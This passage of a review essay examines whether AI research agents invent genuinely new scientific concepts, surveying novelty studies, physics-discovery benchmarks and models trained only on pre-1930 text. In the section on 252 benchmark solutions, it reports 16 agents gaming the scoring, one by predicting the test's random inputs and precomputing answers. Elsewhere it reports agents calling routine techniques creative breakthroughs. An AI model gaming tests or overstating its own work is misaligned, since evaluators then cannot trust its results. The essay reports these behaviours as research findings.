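The same team tested this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a person or the model, and each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying it out. Other experts then reviewed the short papers they wrote. Scores for the AI ideas fell further than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the AI lead disappeared. An idea can apparently seem more original as a proposal than it does after someone has carried it out.

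Neither study can distinguish between the steps of the five-step scale. A reviewer might give the same novelty score, such as 8 out of 10, to a new concept and to an unexpected pairing of two known techniques, which is a step-2 hypothesis.

### Distance from the starting papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used a calculation instead of reviewers, which let them compare 219,655 AI ideas. Each run began with the titles and abstracts of five related papers, called seed papers. The research areas ranged from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Four of the five systems followed published designs, including Sakana's AI Scientist and Google's Co-Scientist, and the fifth only prompted a language model for one idea. All the prompts called for novelty, and one required ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

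For comparison, Tang and Yang took later human papers that cited at least one of the five seed papers. They measured how far each idea or paper had moved from its starting point in four stages:

1. A language model reduced every text to its research question and its method, so that a short proposal and a published paper had the same form.
2. A second model, called an embedding model, turned each of these summaries into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions.
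3. The vectors of the five seed papers were averaged and rescaled to length 1, giving a central direction **c**.
4. The distance of a text with vector **e**, also of length 1, was 1 − **e** · **c**. This is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

The average distance was 0.322 for AI ideas (an angle of about 47 degrees) and 0.410 for the later human papers (about 54 degrees). The AI ideas were closer in all twelve fields. They also resembled each other more than human papers from the same area did. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the following year's most common keywords in their field, while the human papers covered 36.5%.

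This kind of distance detects a change of topic better than a change of concept. The first paper to argue that whales are mammals would share most of its vocabulary with papers that called whales fish, so it would probably score as close to those papers. A paper that applied a standard whale-counting method to seals might score as further away, although it changed no concept.

The people and the systems also had different tasks, since only the systems were given five abstracts and asked for an idea. Some of the human authors may have cited a seed paper only in passing, in a paper about something else, and the calculation would count that paper as far from the seed papers. This probably makes the human papers look somewhat more exploratory than they were.

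Weak models are a less convincing explanation for the gap. Only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the rest used much weaker, fairly small models that anyone can download. But GPT-5.4's ideas stayed closer to the seed papers than those of any small model, at 0.289. They did resemble papers that were about as well cited as the human follow-up work, so they may have been better without being farther from the seed papers. OpenAI has since released more capable models, which this study did not cover.

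### New methods for old questions

Tang and Yang also had a language model compare each AI idea's research question and methods with those in the five seed papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question absent from the seed papers, while 90.4% had a new method.

One example started from five papers on graph neural networks, which learn from data about connected things, such as atoms in a molecule. The papers covered ways for these networks to take account of connections between distant points. One used random walks through the graph, and another, Polynormer, used a technique based on polynomials. The five systems produced ideas named PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN. All five ideas addressed the same question as the seed papers, and most combined parts of those papers' methods.

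Both percentages are relative to only five papers. A method missing from those five may be common elsewhere in the field, so the 90.4% is weak evidence of invention. For the same reason, the 10.5% is probably higher than the share of questions that were new to the field. Even a new question may not require a new concept; asking whether bacteria cause ulcers, for example, did not. A new measure for an existing concept (step 3) would most likely have counted as a method.

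The labels are also less certain than they look. Three language models repeated the labelling as a check, and all three agreed on 74% of the judgements about research questions. If each had called 10.5% of ideas new at random, all three would still have agreed about 72% of the time, almost always on "not new". Tang and Yang also report a value of 0.771 on an agreement statistic designed for unevenly distributed labels, which they take as a sign of reliability. The contrast between questions and methods is large enough to hold even if many labels are wrong, but the 10.5% figure could easily be fairly inaccurate.

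### Scientists judge ideas based on their own papers

For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review), mostly in biology and medicine. A language model extracted each paper's scientific puzzle, background and hypotheses. The team then gave only the puzzle and background to 26 AI models and asked them for hypotheses. A total of 6,749 scientists rated AI hypotheses based on their own papers for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would want to adopt them.

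Nineteen of the 26 models were chat models, which answer straight away. For a given paper, their hypotheses resembled each other more than those of any other group, a pattern Bao and colleagues call a "hivemind". Five others were reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Their hypotheses differed more from each other, from the chat models' hypotheses and from the human ones. Bao and colleagues could not robustly conclude whether reasoning models or scientists covered the wider range, so the "lack of imagination to diverge" in their title applies mainly to the chat models.

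The second half of the title, about negation, applies to both kinds. A null hypothesis is the claim that there is no effect, relationship or difference, for example that a drug does not change survival. According to the abstract, no model spontaneously proposes one, but the results support only a weaker claim. Scientists seldom proposed null hypotheses, and every model, including systems that could search the web, did so even less often.

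A null hypothesis normally uses existing concepts, so it belongs at step 2. However, null results have helped to overturn concepts. In 1887, Michelson and Morley looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, and found nothing close to the effect they expected. Physicists later gave up the ether. A system that rarely suggests that an expected effect is missing is less likely to find results that challenge its concepts, but this does not show that it would be unable to revise a concept after seeing such a result.

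The study's design ruled out most conceptual change. The models received puzzles that the authors had already framed, and they could earn no credit for posing better ones. The ratings may also have discouraged change. Scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they considered them less novel, and they gave much more weight to whether a hypothesis was probably true than to whether it was new.

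Scientists rated the AI hypotheses in the social sciences as less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than those in the other fields. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because social scientists disagree about what they are studying, so a model has no consensus to imitate. If they are right, the systems are weakest in fields where concepts are least settled. But the social sciences differ from biology in many other ways, and the study did not isolate the effect of this disagreement.

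Bao and colleagues also tested whether automatic measures of novelty could predict which of two hypotheses the same scientist had rated as more novel. Distance between embeddings, language models acting as judges and several other common methods all did about as well as chance. This does not overturn Tang and Yang's result, because an average over 200,000 ideas can reveal a difference that can't be seen in a single pair. But it suggests that their distances are evidence that AI ideas stay on nearby topics, not a direct measure of how original experts would find those ideas.

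### Three novel solutions out of 252

Written ideas leave out anything a system might discover while working on a problem. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined finished work instead. They gave seven leading models 36 engineering and machine-learning tasks, such as training a model to solve visual mathematics problems or making a piece of code run faster. The models had between 2 and 12 hours per task and could test and revise their solutions as many times as the time limit allowed. Each model tried each task three times, and the researchers kept each model's best attempt at each task, for a total of 252 solutions.

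They then had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the solutions into eight categories, based on the changes to the code, the history of those changes and the agent's own journal. The largest category contained 111 solutions that combined several known techniques. Another 16 solutions exploited the way the task was scored. In one of these, the agent was supposed to compare a million pairs of strings quickly. It worked out how the test generated its "random" strings, calculated all the answers before timing began, and then looked them up.

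A solution counted as novel only if its approach was clearly outside the standard ones for its task. Li and colleagues manually reviewed every solution that Claude had labelled novel, and kept three. One task was to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits as possible in its stored numbers. The usual approach is to rank the bits by how much each affects the network's errors, but LongCat-2.0 found a small group of bits in a part of the network that everything else depended on. In another task, Kimi-K2.7-Code turned predicting the next frame of a video into estimating how things in the picture were moving and correcting what was left over. The third solution was GLM-5.2's design for a circuit that compares numbers without using any spare bits.

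Li and colleagues attribute the novelty in all three to seeing the task differently and using familiar components in an unusual way. This changes part of the framing, which most results in this section do not do. But the goal and the score stayed the same, and none needed a term that engineers did not already have, so all three are at step 2.

The manual review makes it unlikely that any of the three is a false alarm, but it could not find novel solutions that Claude had missed. Claude was told to choose an ordinary category whenever it was unsure, so three is better read as a minimum. Claude also judged only the final solution from the highest-scoring of three attempts. If an agent had an original idea, got a poor score and went back to a standard technique, the idea would not have been counted. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to AI systems optimising AI and computing tasks, and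 caution that it may not extend to more open-ended scientific discovery.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) came closer to open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. This suggests that competent engineering was not enough to satisfy experts. However, the study involved only two papers, and people had chosen the questions. The judges had also already answered the questions in their own way, which may have affected their verdicts, since the scientists in Bao and colleagues' study favoured hypotheses like their own.

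### Old ideas under new names

All of these counts can be wrong if a system describes a known idea in unfamiliar words. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) looked for this in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*. They asked 13 experts to search for existing work that resembled each of 50 AI-generated research documents, whereas Si's reviewers had scored novelty. Gupta and Pruthi concluded that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an earlier paper, with each part of the method matching a part of the original, or borrowed heavily from one. They confirmed these cases with the researchers who wrote the earlier papers. The documents did not credit their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching them.

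A document that matches an earlier method one-to-one relabels that method in the strictest sense. The result also casts some doubt on earlier novelty ratings, because reviewers can mark down an unoriginal idea only if they recognise it, and finding the source of a paraphrase can take much longer than scoring a proposal.

AI scientists often mistake established ideas for new ones when they check their own proposals. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, found that the system judged novelty with simple keyword searches and wrongly classed several established ideas as new. One was micro-batching, a standard way of splitting up the data used at each step of training. Keyword searches are especially bad at catching old ideas under new names, because the earlier papers don't contain the new names.

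More recent agents still overrate familiar techniques. In *Automating ML for Science* (October 2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues reported on agents that tried to improve machine-learning models for 20 scientific benchmarks, on subjects from dark matter to dead trees. On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the best published result. Most of the gains came from routine changes, such as using a larger network or adjusting the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training. But in their reasoning, the agents regularly described standard techniques as creative ideas. Claude Code, for example, repeatedly treated lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve as a creative breakthrough, although researchers have done this for years.

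Zhong and colleagues describe this as a recurring problem but do not give a count in their account of it. The problem also concerns what the agents believed about their work, which is separate from how good the work was. An agent's claim to have found a new concept is weak evidence by itself, because the same agent may make that claim about a textbook method.

Their study also contains the best counterexample. The task was to predict the state of an electrical grid, and the usual approach trained a network to match known solutions. After Zhong and colleagues added written instructions that pushed the agent towards bolder ideas, it found that the benchmark's score could be calculated from the laws of electric circuits, without any known solutions. It made that score the main training target in place of matching known solutions, then used the same laws to correct the network's predictions.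 The error fell by 91%, compared with 64% without the instructions. Changing the training target in this way is hard to dismiss as tuning, but it is still not step 3, because the score already existed.

### Whether human papers do any better

Most human papers also recombine known ideas, so a low rate of novelty in AI work may not be specific to AI. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) analysed which journals were cited together in 17.9 million papers. The papers with the highest impact mostly combined sources in very conventional ways, with a few unusual combinations added. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015) studied millions of biomedical abstracts and found that riskier strategies, such as introducing new chemicals or new relationships between them, were rare. New concepts must be even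 rarer, because a new chemical seldom needs one.

The objection is strongest against Li and colleagues, who found that 3 of 252 solutions (1.2%) were novel but did not report how many human solutions would pass the same test. Each of their 36 tasks came with a solution written by an expert, so they could have classified those too. That would not have helped much, because if 1.2% of expert solutions were also novel, they would expect to find less than one among the 36. The 24% borrowing rate is hard to interpret for a similar reason, since some human proposals would also turn out to have close predecessors if 13 experts searched for them.

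Tang and Yang also measured distances for human papers, and the objection does not explain the results. If people and AI systems recombined ideas to the same extent, the human papers should have been about as close to the seed papers as the AI ideas were, but they were further away in every field. AI assistance in the human papers is unlikely to have distorted this much, because the gap was already 0.081 for papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and was 0.093 for papers from 2024. However, the study gives no human figure for the split between new questions and new methods, which is its closest measure of concept revision. Human papers might also keep an existing question and change the method 90% of the time.

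In Bao and colleagues' study, people's ideas were more varied than those of the chat models, but the comparison with reasoning models was inconclusive. People also proposed more null hypotheses than any model. In Si's first study, the AI ideas did better than the human ones.

These results may be more consistent than they seem. People did worst when they had to produce an idea on demand, and did better when the comparison used finished work. A published paper has survived months of revision, and its authors have probably dropped several weaker ideas, while Tang and Yang counted nearly everything the systems produced. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from what researchers do after they have an idea, when an experiment fails or a colleague objects. Chang's account of the thermometer gives reason to expect this, since each change to the concept of temperature followed a conflict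 that came up during the work. A comparison of first ideas would not measure this later work, whether by people or by AI systems.

Nobody has yet measured how often human papers introduce a new concept in a way that can be compared with AI output. If the rate were one paper in a thousand, to take a figure for illustration, a group of 252 human solutions would contain no new concept about 78% of the time, so finding none among 252 AI solutions would be weak evidence of a difference. At the same rate, 219,655 ideas would include about 220 new concepts. Tang and Yang's collection is therefore large enough for a test, and they have already summarised the human follow-up papers in the same format as the AI ideas. Experts would still have to read a large sample of both without knowing which was which, and check every apparent new concept against the older literature.

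## Tests in which the needed concept is withheld

New concepts are hard to count in a large set of ideas, partly because nobody knows beforehand which concepts the set should contain. A controlled test avoids this difficulty. The experimenter picks a problem that a particular concept solves, withholds that concept from the model, and checks whether the model arrives at it anyway. Because the experimenter knows the answer, the score does not depend on a reviewer's judgment of novelty, and a failure can show which idea was missing.

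Some researchers build a simulated world with its own laws, where the textbook answer is wrong. Others train a model only on text written before the concept existed. Either way, they have to make sure a model can't score well without the concept.

### Predicting orbits without a concept of force

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a gravitational force, a concept that also applied to tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would make the same step from predicting planets' positions to the concept of a gravitational force.

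They simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws, recorded where the planets were at regular intervals, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next positions. It did this accurately, even for solar systems that it had not seen. They then trained it a little further on examples of the force acting on a planet at each point in its orbit. Newton's law gives the strength of this force as

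*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A network that already represented something like force should have needed only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues also searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The formula bore no resemblance to Newton's law, and they got a different one for each slice of the data.

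The general version of their test is close to the idea that a concept groups cases. In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so a player who understands the game treats those sequences alike. Vafa and colleagues retrained a network on many small, made-up tasks in which the right answer depended only on the position. They then calculated two probabilities, where *m*(*x*) is the network's answer for a sequence *x*:

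- *R* = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′)) for two sequences that lead to the same position.
- *D* = P(*m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*x*′)) for two sequences that lead to different positions.

A network that groups cases by position scores highly on both *R* and *D*. One that gives the same answer to everything gets a perfect *R* but a *D* of zero. The Othello networks tended to group sequences by which moves were legal next, which was all their original training had required.

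None of these networks was an AI scientist. They were trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, and they could not use language or run experiments. A follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), points out that the orbit network failed even with 20 billion tokens of training data (tokens are the small units that such networks read), and that the reason was still unclear. A different network design might therefore do better. But the result shows that accurate predictions are weak evidence that a model has the concept behind them.

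### A world with invisible matter

For this reason, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, scored predictions and explanations separately. They built 22 simulated worlds in which particles move under unusual laws. In one world, an AI agent can see 20 particles and release five probes, which feel gravity but exert none. Ten more particles, hidden from the agent, also pull on the probes. These hidden particles are a small version of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from the way galaxies rotate.

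Each session has the same four parts:

1. The agent reads that it is in a simulated universe and that its task is to discover the laws there.
2. It has up to 16 rounds of experiments. In each one it typically chooses where to release particles, how fast they should move and when to measure them. The simulator returns their positions and velocities, with some random noise added.
3. It can propose a law at any point and have a program fit the law's unknown constants to the data so far.
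4. At the end, it submits the law as computer code, along with a short explanation in plain language.

The prediction score measures how well the submitted code predicts the paths of particles the agent has never seen. The error is the average squared distance between the predicted and true positions, divided by the variance of the true paths, so 0 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 gives the explanation score, from 0 to 1, by comparing the agent's explanation with a scoring guide written by experts. To pass a world, an agent needs an error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9.

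Eleven models made five attempts at each world:

| Model | Explanation score | Prediction error | Worlds passed per attempt (%) | Worlds passed within five attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 9.1 |
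| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.23 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.22 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.10 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |

Even the two strongest models consistently failed when they had to infer something hidden. In the dark-matter world, neither ever proposed unseen particles. In the runs that Wiemann and colleagues describe, Opus 4.7 made the visible particles pull harder, while GPT-5.5 added a general pull towards the centre or prescribed how the visible particles moved. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain and attributed this to noise and chaotic motion.

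Another world contains 30 fixed particles of three types that look the same. One type attracts the probes, another attracts them three times as strongly, and the third repels them. This world calls for differentiation, Thagard's term for splitting one kind into several. In all ten runs, the two models submitted a law in which every particle had the same strength. In two of these runs, Opus 4.7 had worked out from the data that the particles differed, but it discarded this result as overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern).

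A third world has two ordinary dimensions and a small third one that is tightly rolled up. Gravity in two dimensions is proportional to 1/*r*, but the extra dimension makes it follow 1/*r*² at short distances and 1/*r* only at long ones. An agent therefore has to detect that no single rule fits at every distance. One of the weaker models, gpt-oss-120b, produced an ordinary inverse-square law with some friction, and its explanation scored 0.2.

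Success also depended partly on luck. In a world where the force switches regularly between attraction and repulsion, Opus 4.7 noticed an oscillation in one run, measured over longer periods, and solved the problem. In another run it guessed from the first few moments that the force law was constant, measured over even shorter periods, and never saw the force change.

### Better predictions, worse explanations

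GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Opus 4.7 passed the most worlds and had the highest explanation score, 0.61 compared with 0.59 for GPT-5.5. That gap is too small to mean much by itself. The models differed more clearly in how they responded to extra experiments. GPT-5.5 gave better explanations than Opus 4.7 with two, four or eight rounds, but its explanations did not improve significantly after the fourth round, although its predictions kept getting more accurate. Opus 4.7's explanations kept improving and overtook GPT-5.5's at 16 rounds.

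Wiemann and colleagues think that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants. If so, it was refining its first idea of the law instead of replacing it. Their analysis of failed runs gives this some support. In 9 of GPT-5.5's 20 failures, the main problem was that it had not considered the right kind of law, compared with 6 of 30 for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 more often chose experiments that could not distinguish between rival explanations. However, Opus 4.7 classified the failures, including its own.

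The explanation score can also penalise a correct law stated in unexpected words. In one world, the law comes from a fractional Laplacian, a generalisation of the mathematical rule that produces ordinary gravity. Qwen3.5 described an inverse-square attraction, and its predictions had a mean squared error of only 0.0005, but its explanation scored 0.5 because it did not mention the fractional Laplacian. In two dimensions, however, a fractional Laplacian with exponent ½ gives exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. Qwen3.5's fitted constant was about 0.17, so it had probably found the right law.

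That can't explain the failures in the dark-matter world, where the predictions were also badly wrong. But it does mean that a low explanation score with very accurate predictions needs a closer look before anyone concludes that the model lacks the concept.

### What the prompt gives away

Agents in DiscoverPhysics learn from the prompt that the laws of physics may not be the usual ones, so they know there is something to find. They also get a list of the quantities they can vary. Two other benchmarks give some idea of how much this kind of help matters.

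Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSGYM*, gave models 97 physics problems and asked them to find the equation connecting one quantity to several others. The models could run up to 100 experiments per problem by choosing values and seeing the result. There were four levels of help:

1. The model reads a description of the physical set-up, the names of the variables and what they mean.
2. The description of the set-up is missing.
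3. The meanings of the variables are also missing.
4. Neutral labels replace the names too, so that *m* for mass might become "var_1".

Between the first level and the last, the success rate fell from 66% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 63% to 28% for OpenAI's o4-mini, and 23% to 12% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the problems they solved, Gemini and o4-mini partly compensated for the missing information by running two to three times as many experiments. They solved problems with ten or more variables only when given the full description.

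This shows that the models relied heavily on what they already knew about physics, either to recognise a standard problem or to work out the equation from the description. But on some problems, a model succeeded with less help and failed with more. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't use prior knowledge consistently. Chance may also explain part of it, since models in DiscoverPhysics often failed at a problem on one attempt and solved it on another.

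Even the hardest level of PhysGym supplies most of the framing. It gives the model the quantity to explain and the other quantities it can change. In Battleday and Gershman's terms, the model already has *x* and *y*. Removing the name "mass" is very different from requiring a model with no concept of mass to discover that such a quantity would be useful.

### Exploring without a task

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also withheld the research question in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* Their test, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with balls, boxes and sometimes coloured tiles. The model has up to 100 turns and can push, throw and hold objects or build its own instruments. The prompt explains how to do these things, but its only instruction about what to investigate is "Explore freely and report what you learn". Fourteen of the 15 rooms each break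 one law of ordinary physics, and the other is normal.

To score a discovery, a model must correctly identify the altered law and when it applies, and support every claim with experiments it actually ran. Of the 12 models tested, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made any discoveries, at a rate of 16.7%. The published percentages suggest that each room was tried three times, which would make this 7 out of 42 runs.

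In one room, a constant force pushes a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches this force off for ten seconds. GPT-6 Astra was holding a blue ball and preparing a different experiment when the red ball started to move. It postponed its plan, measured the delay before the red ball moved again, and tested whether pushing the blue ball also restarted the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw similar behaviour and carried on with its original plan.

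In another room, balls swap colours when they touch. After GPT-6 Astra had seen two collisions between a red and a blue ball, two explanations fitted equally well. Either the balls exchanged colours, or each one independently flipped between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra then made two red balls collide. Flipping would have turned both blue, but both stayed red.

Only one model succeeded, but the others were better at finding laws than that result suggests. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in 16.7% of runs, almost as often as GPT-6 Astra (19.0%), but none of Opus 5's reports passed the check on evidence. Long reports may have been especially likely to fail that check, because a single unsupported claim was enough to fail a report. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was itself an OpenAI model, and the two OpenAI models it assessed had the highest pass rates for evidence. GPT-6 Astra's claims may simply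 have been better supported, but a second judge from another company would make the result more convincing.

False alarms were also common. In the room with normal physics, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports because they claimed a strange law that did not exist or gave an unsupported explanation. A system that reports anomalies everywhere will sometimes find a real one, so it is reasonable to require evidence, even if the judge did so unevenly.

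Yang and colleagues then told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be unusual, asked it to find them, and gave it a clue for each room. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6%, which suggests it sometimes failed because it had not detected anything to investigate. But the increase was only about five runs, and it still failed most of the time. Raising the limit from 100 to 500 turns did not help, because GPT-6 Astra usually stopped after about 40. Removing its ability to build instruments reduced its discovery rate to 4.8%.

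### Familiar concepts in unfamiliar worlds

None of these worlds requires a concept new to the models. Physicists have written about dark matter and extra dimensions for decades, so both ideas are in the models' training data. An agent that solves the dark-matter world has recognised that a known concept applies to a new case. Doing so is difficult and useful, but the agent's idea would be a step-2 hypothesis on the five-step scale.

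LongChang's laws are less likely to appear in a textbook, so simple recall is less of a concern. But ordinary words can describe them completely. For example, "Pushing anything switches off the red ball's force for ten seconds" is surprising but uses only familiar concepts, so these discoveries are also at step 2.

An unseen object can explain some anomalies, but others require a new concept. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers soon found Neptune where he had predicted. He later tried the same explanation for a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for this planet, which he called Vulcan, but it did not exist. Mercury's orbit made sense only after Albert Einstein replaced Newton's concept of gravity. A test based on hidden particles checks whether a model can propose an unseen object,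 as Le Verrier did with Neptune, but not whether it can replace a concept, as Einstein did.

Failures in these tests can still be informative, because if a model doesn't think of invisible matter when it knows the concept and the data require it, there is less reason to expect it to invent such a concept from nothing. But some failures had little to do with concepts. GPT-5.5 failed eight runs mainly because its code could not handle particles passing very close to each other. Wiemann and colleagues also tested both leading models at their default reasoning settings, and both companies have since released stronger models.

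It would be hard to fix this by designing stranger worlds, because designers can only build worlds around concepts people already have, and anything well known is probably in the training data. The alternative is to remove the concept from the training data.

### Physics before Einstein

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would regard success as proof of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* dates the proposal to an interview in Bangalore in February 2026.

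General relativity is a good test case for concept revision. Einstein stopped treating gravity as a force between masses and explained it as the curvature of space and time, which is clearly step 5. The irregularity in Mercury's orbit was already well known by 1911, so the model could check its answer against it.

However, the cut-off date would give the model a considerable head start. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single four-dimensional geometry. The model would still have to conclude that matter curves this geometry and find the right equations.

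Michael Hla built GPT-1900, a small model with an earlier cut-off. He trained its 3.29 billion parameters on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to the documentation for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he then trained it on more physics texts and some example answers before using reinforcement learning on experimental results that contradict nineteenth-century physics.

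One such result is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is high enough. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light carries energy in separate packets, the concept missing from GPT-1900's training text. During reinforcement learning, the model reads about an observation like this and writes an explanation of why the old physics fails. The explanation receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring explanations more likely.

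This version scored 0.58 on a set of such problems, and Hla reports that a later one, v11, did better. The score is difficult to interpret because the documentation does not define the scale or include any of the model's answers. Hla also kept the version from the point in training with the highest evaluation score, so 0.58 is probably somewhat higher than the model would score on new problems.

The training may also have given away part of the answer. If the scoring favoured explanations that resembled modern physics, it could have steered the model towards energy packets without showing it any modern text. The choice of problems was another hint, because Hla picked observations he knew would overturn the old physics, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to decide which of many unexplained results were important. GPT-6 Astra did better in LongChang once it had information about what kind of thing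 to look for, and GPT-1900 always had this advantage.

### Small models and leaked facts

Two larger models came out in 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has a cut-off just before the First World War. The paper also compares how accurately such models answer questions about historical events from before and after their cut-off dates. Any correct answer about a later event suggests that modern information has leaked into the model's training.

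| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training text (billions of tokens) | Earlier events recalled (%) | Later events recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 | 22 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 | 54 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 | 260 | 53.3 | 0.9 |

These figures use the more lenient of two scoring rules, which does not require the correct year. For TypewriterLM and Talkie-1930, they use the versions further trained to answer questions. The low leakage rates may partly reflect poor recall, since a model that recalls few events from its own period will also recall few of the modern facts in its training data. Luo and colleagues make the same point and found leakage mainly in the models with the best recall.

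Some details of the Second World War and the later division of Germany leaked into Talkie-1930, although Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out documents that seemed too modern. Old books can have new introductions or footnotes, and library catalogues sometimes record the wrong date. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a series that began before 1913. The catalogue listed the series under its first year, so later volumes passed the filter.

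This type of leak is especially worrying for a test based on relativity. Scientific journals are also long-running series, so a journal founded in 1850 might bring articles from the 1920s into the training text. A few pages on curved space would compromise the test far more than a stray fact about Roosevelt. To trust a success, researchers would have to search the training text for the specific concept, because a low overall leakage rate would not rule out its presence.

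Modern ideas can also enter a model when developers teach it to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge Talkie's answers and to generate practice conversations, and an earlier version picked up the modern habit of answering in lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. They took its practice answers from old documents and rejected any that contained words missing from the source passage, apart from basic words such as "the". This makes modern concepts less likely to slip in, but it also limits how much the model can practise reasoning in its own words.

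The models' training data may also contain too little physics. Talkie and TypewriterLM were both trained almost entirely on English text, while Einstein and Minkowski published mainly in German. Royal Society scientific papers make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text, although its collection of library books includes some science. A model could fail to reach general relativity simply because its training data lacked the work that Einstein started from.

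The more basic problem is that these models have limited ability. On a set of harder school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and Talkie scored 35.6%. Levine and colleagues also tested whether Talkie could learn to program from a few examples, although it had not been trained on text about digital computers. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, Talkie changed a plus sign to a minus to produce the decoding function. They see this as a sign that it understood inverses, but all its correct programs were either one simple line or small changes to an example.

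A model at this level would almost certainly fail Hassabis's test, and its failure would be very weak evidence of what a frontier model could do. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would be a large improvement. But Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are far more capable than the original ChatGPT, could not infer invisible matter in a simple simulated world, even with the concept in their training data.

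A smaller conceptual step would make a better test for now. Levine and colleagues suggest checking whether models can arrive at inventions made after their cut-off dates, such as a 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. The helicopter need not require a new concept, because engineers had been trying to build one for years and a model with a 1930 cut-off could propose a better design using existing terms. Turing gave a precise meaning to the vague idea of a calculation that someone can carry out by following rules, then used it to prove that no such procedure can settle every mathematical question. A model that did this without help from leaked text would have revised a concept.

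## How research agents respond to evidence against them

People usually revise a concept after it has clashed with evidence several times, as in the epistemic iteration that improved thermometers. An agent that overlooks or ignores these clashes won't be prompted to revise anything. In DiscoverPhysics, for example, Opus 4.7 dismissed a large unexplained acceleration as noise. Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents disregard conflicting evidence, but they all concern belief revision, so they bear only indirectly on concepts.

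### Labelling the steps of an investigation

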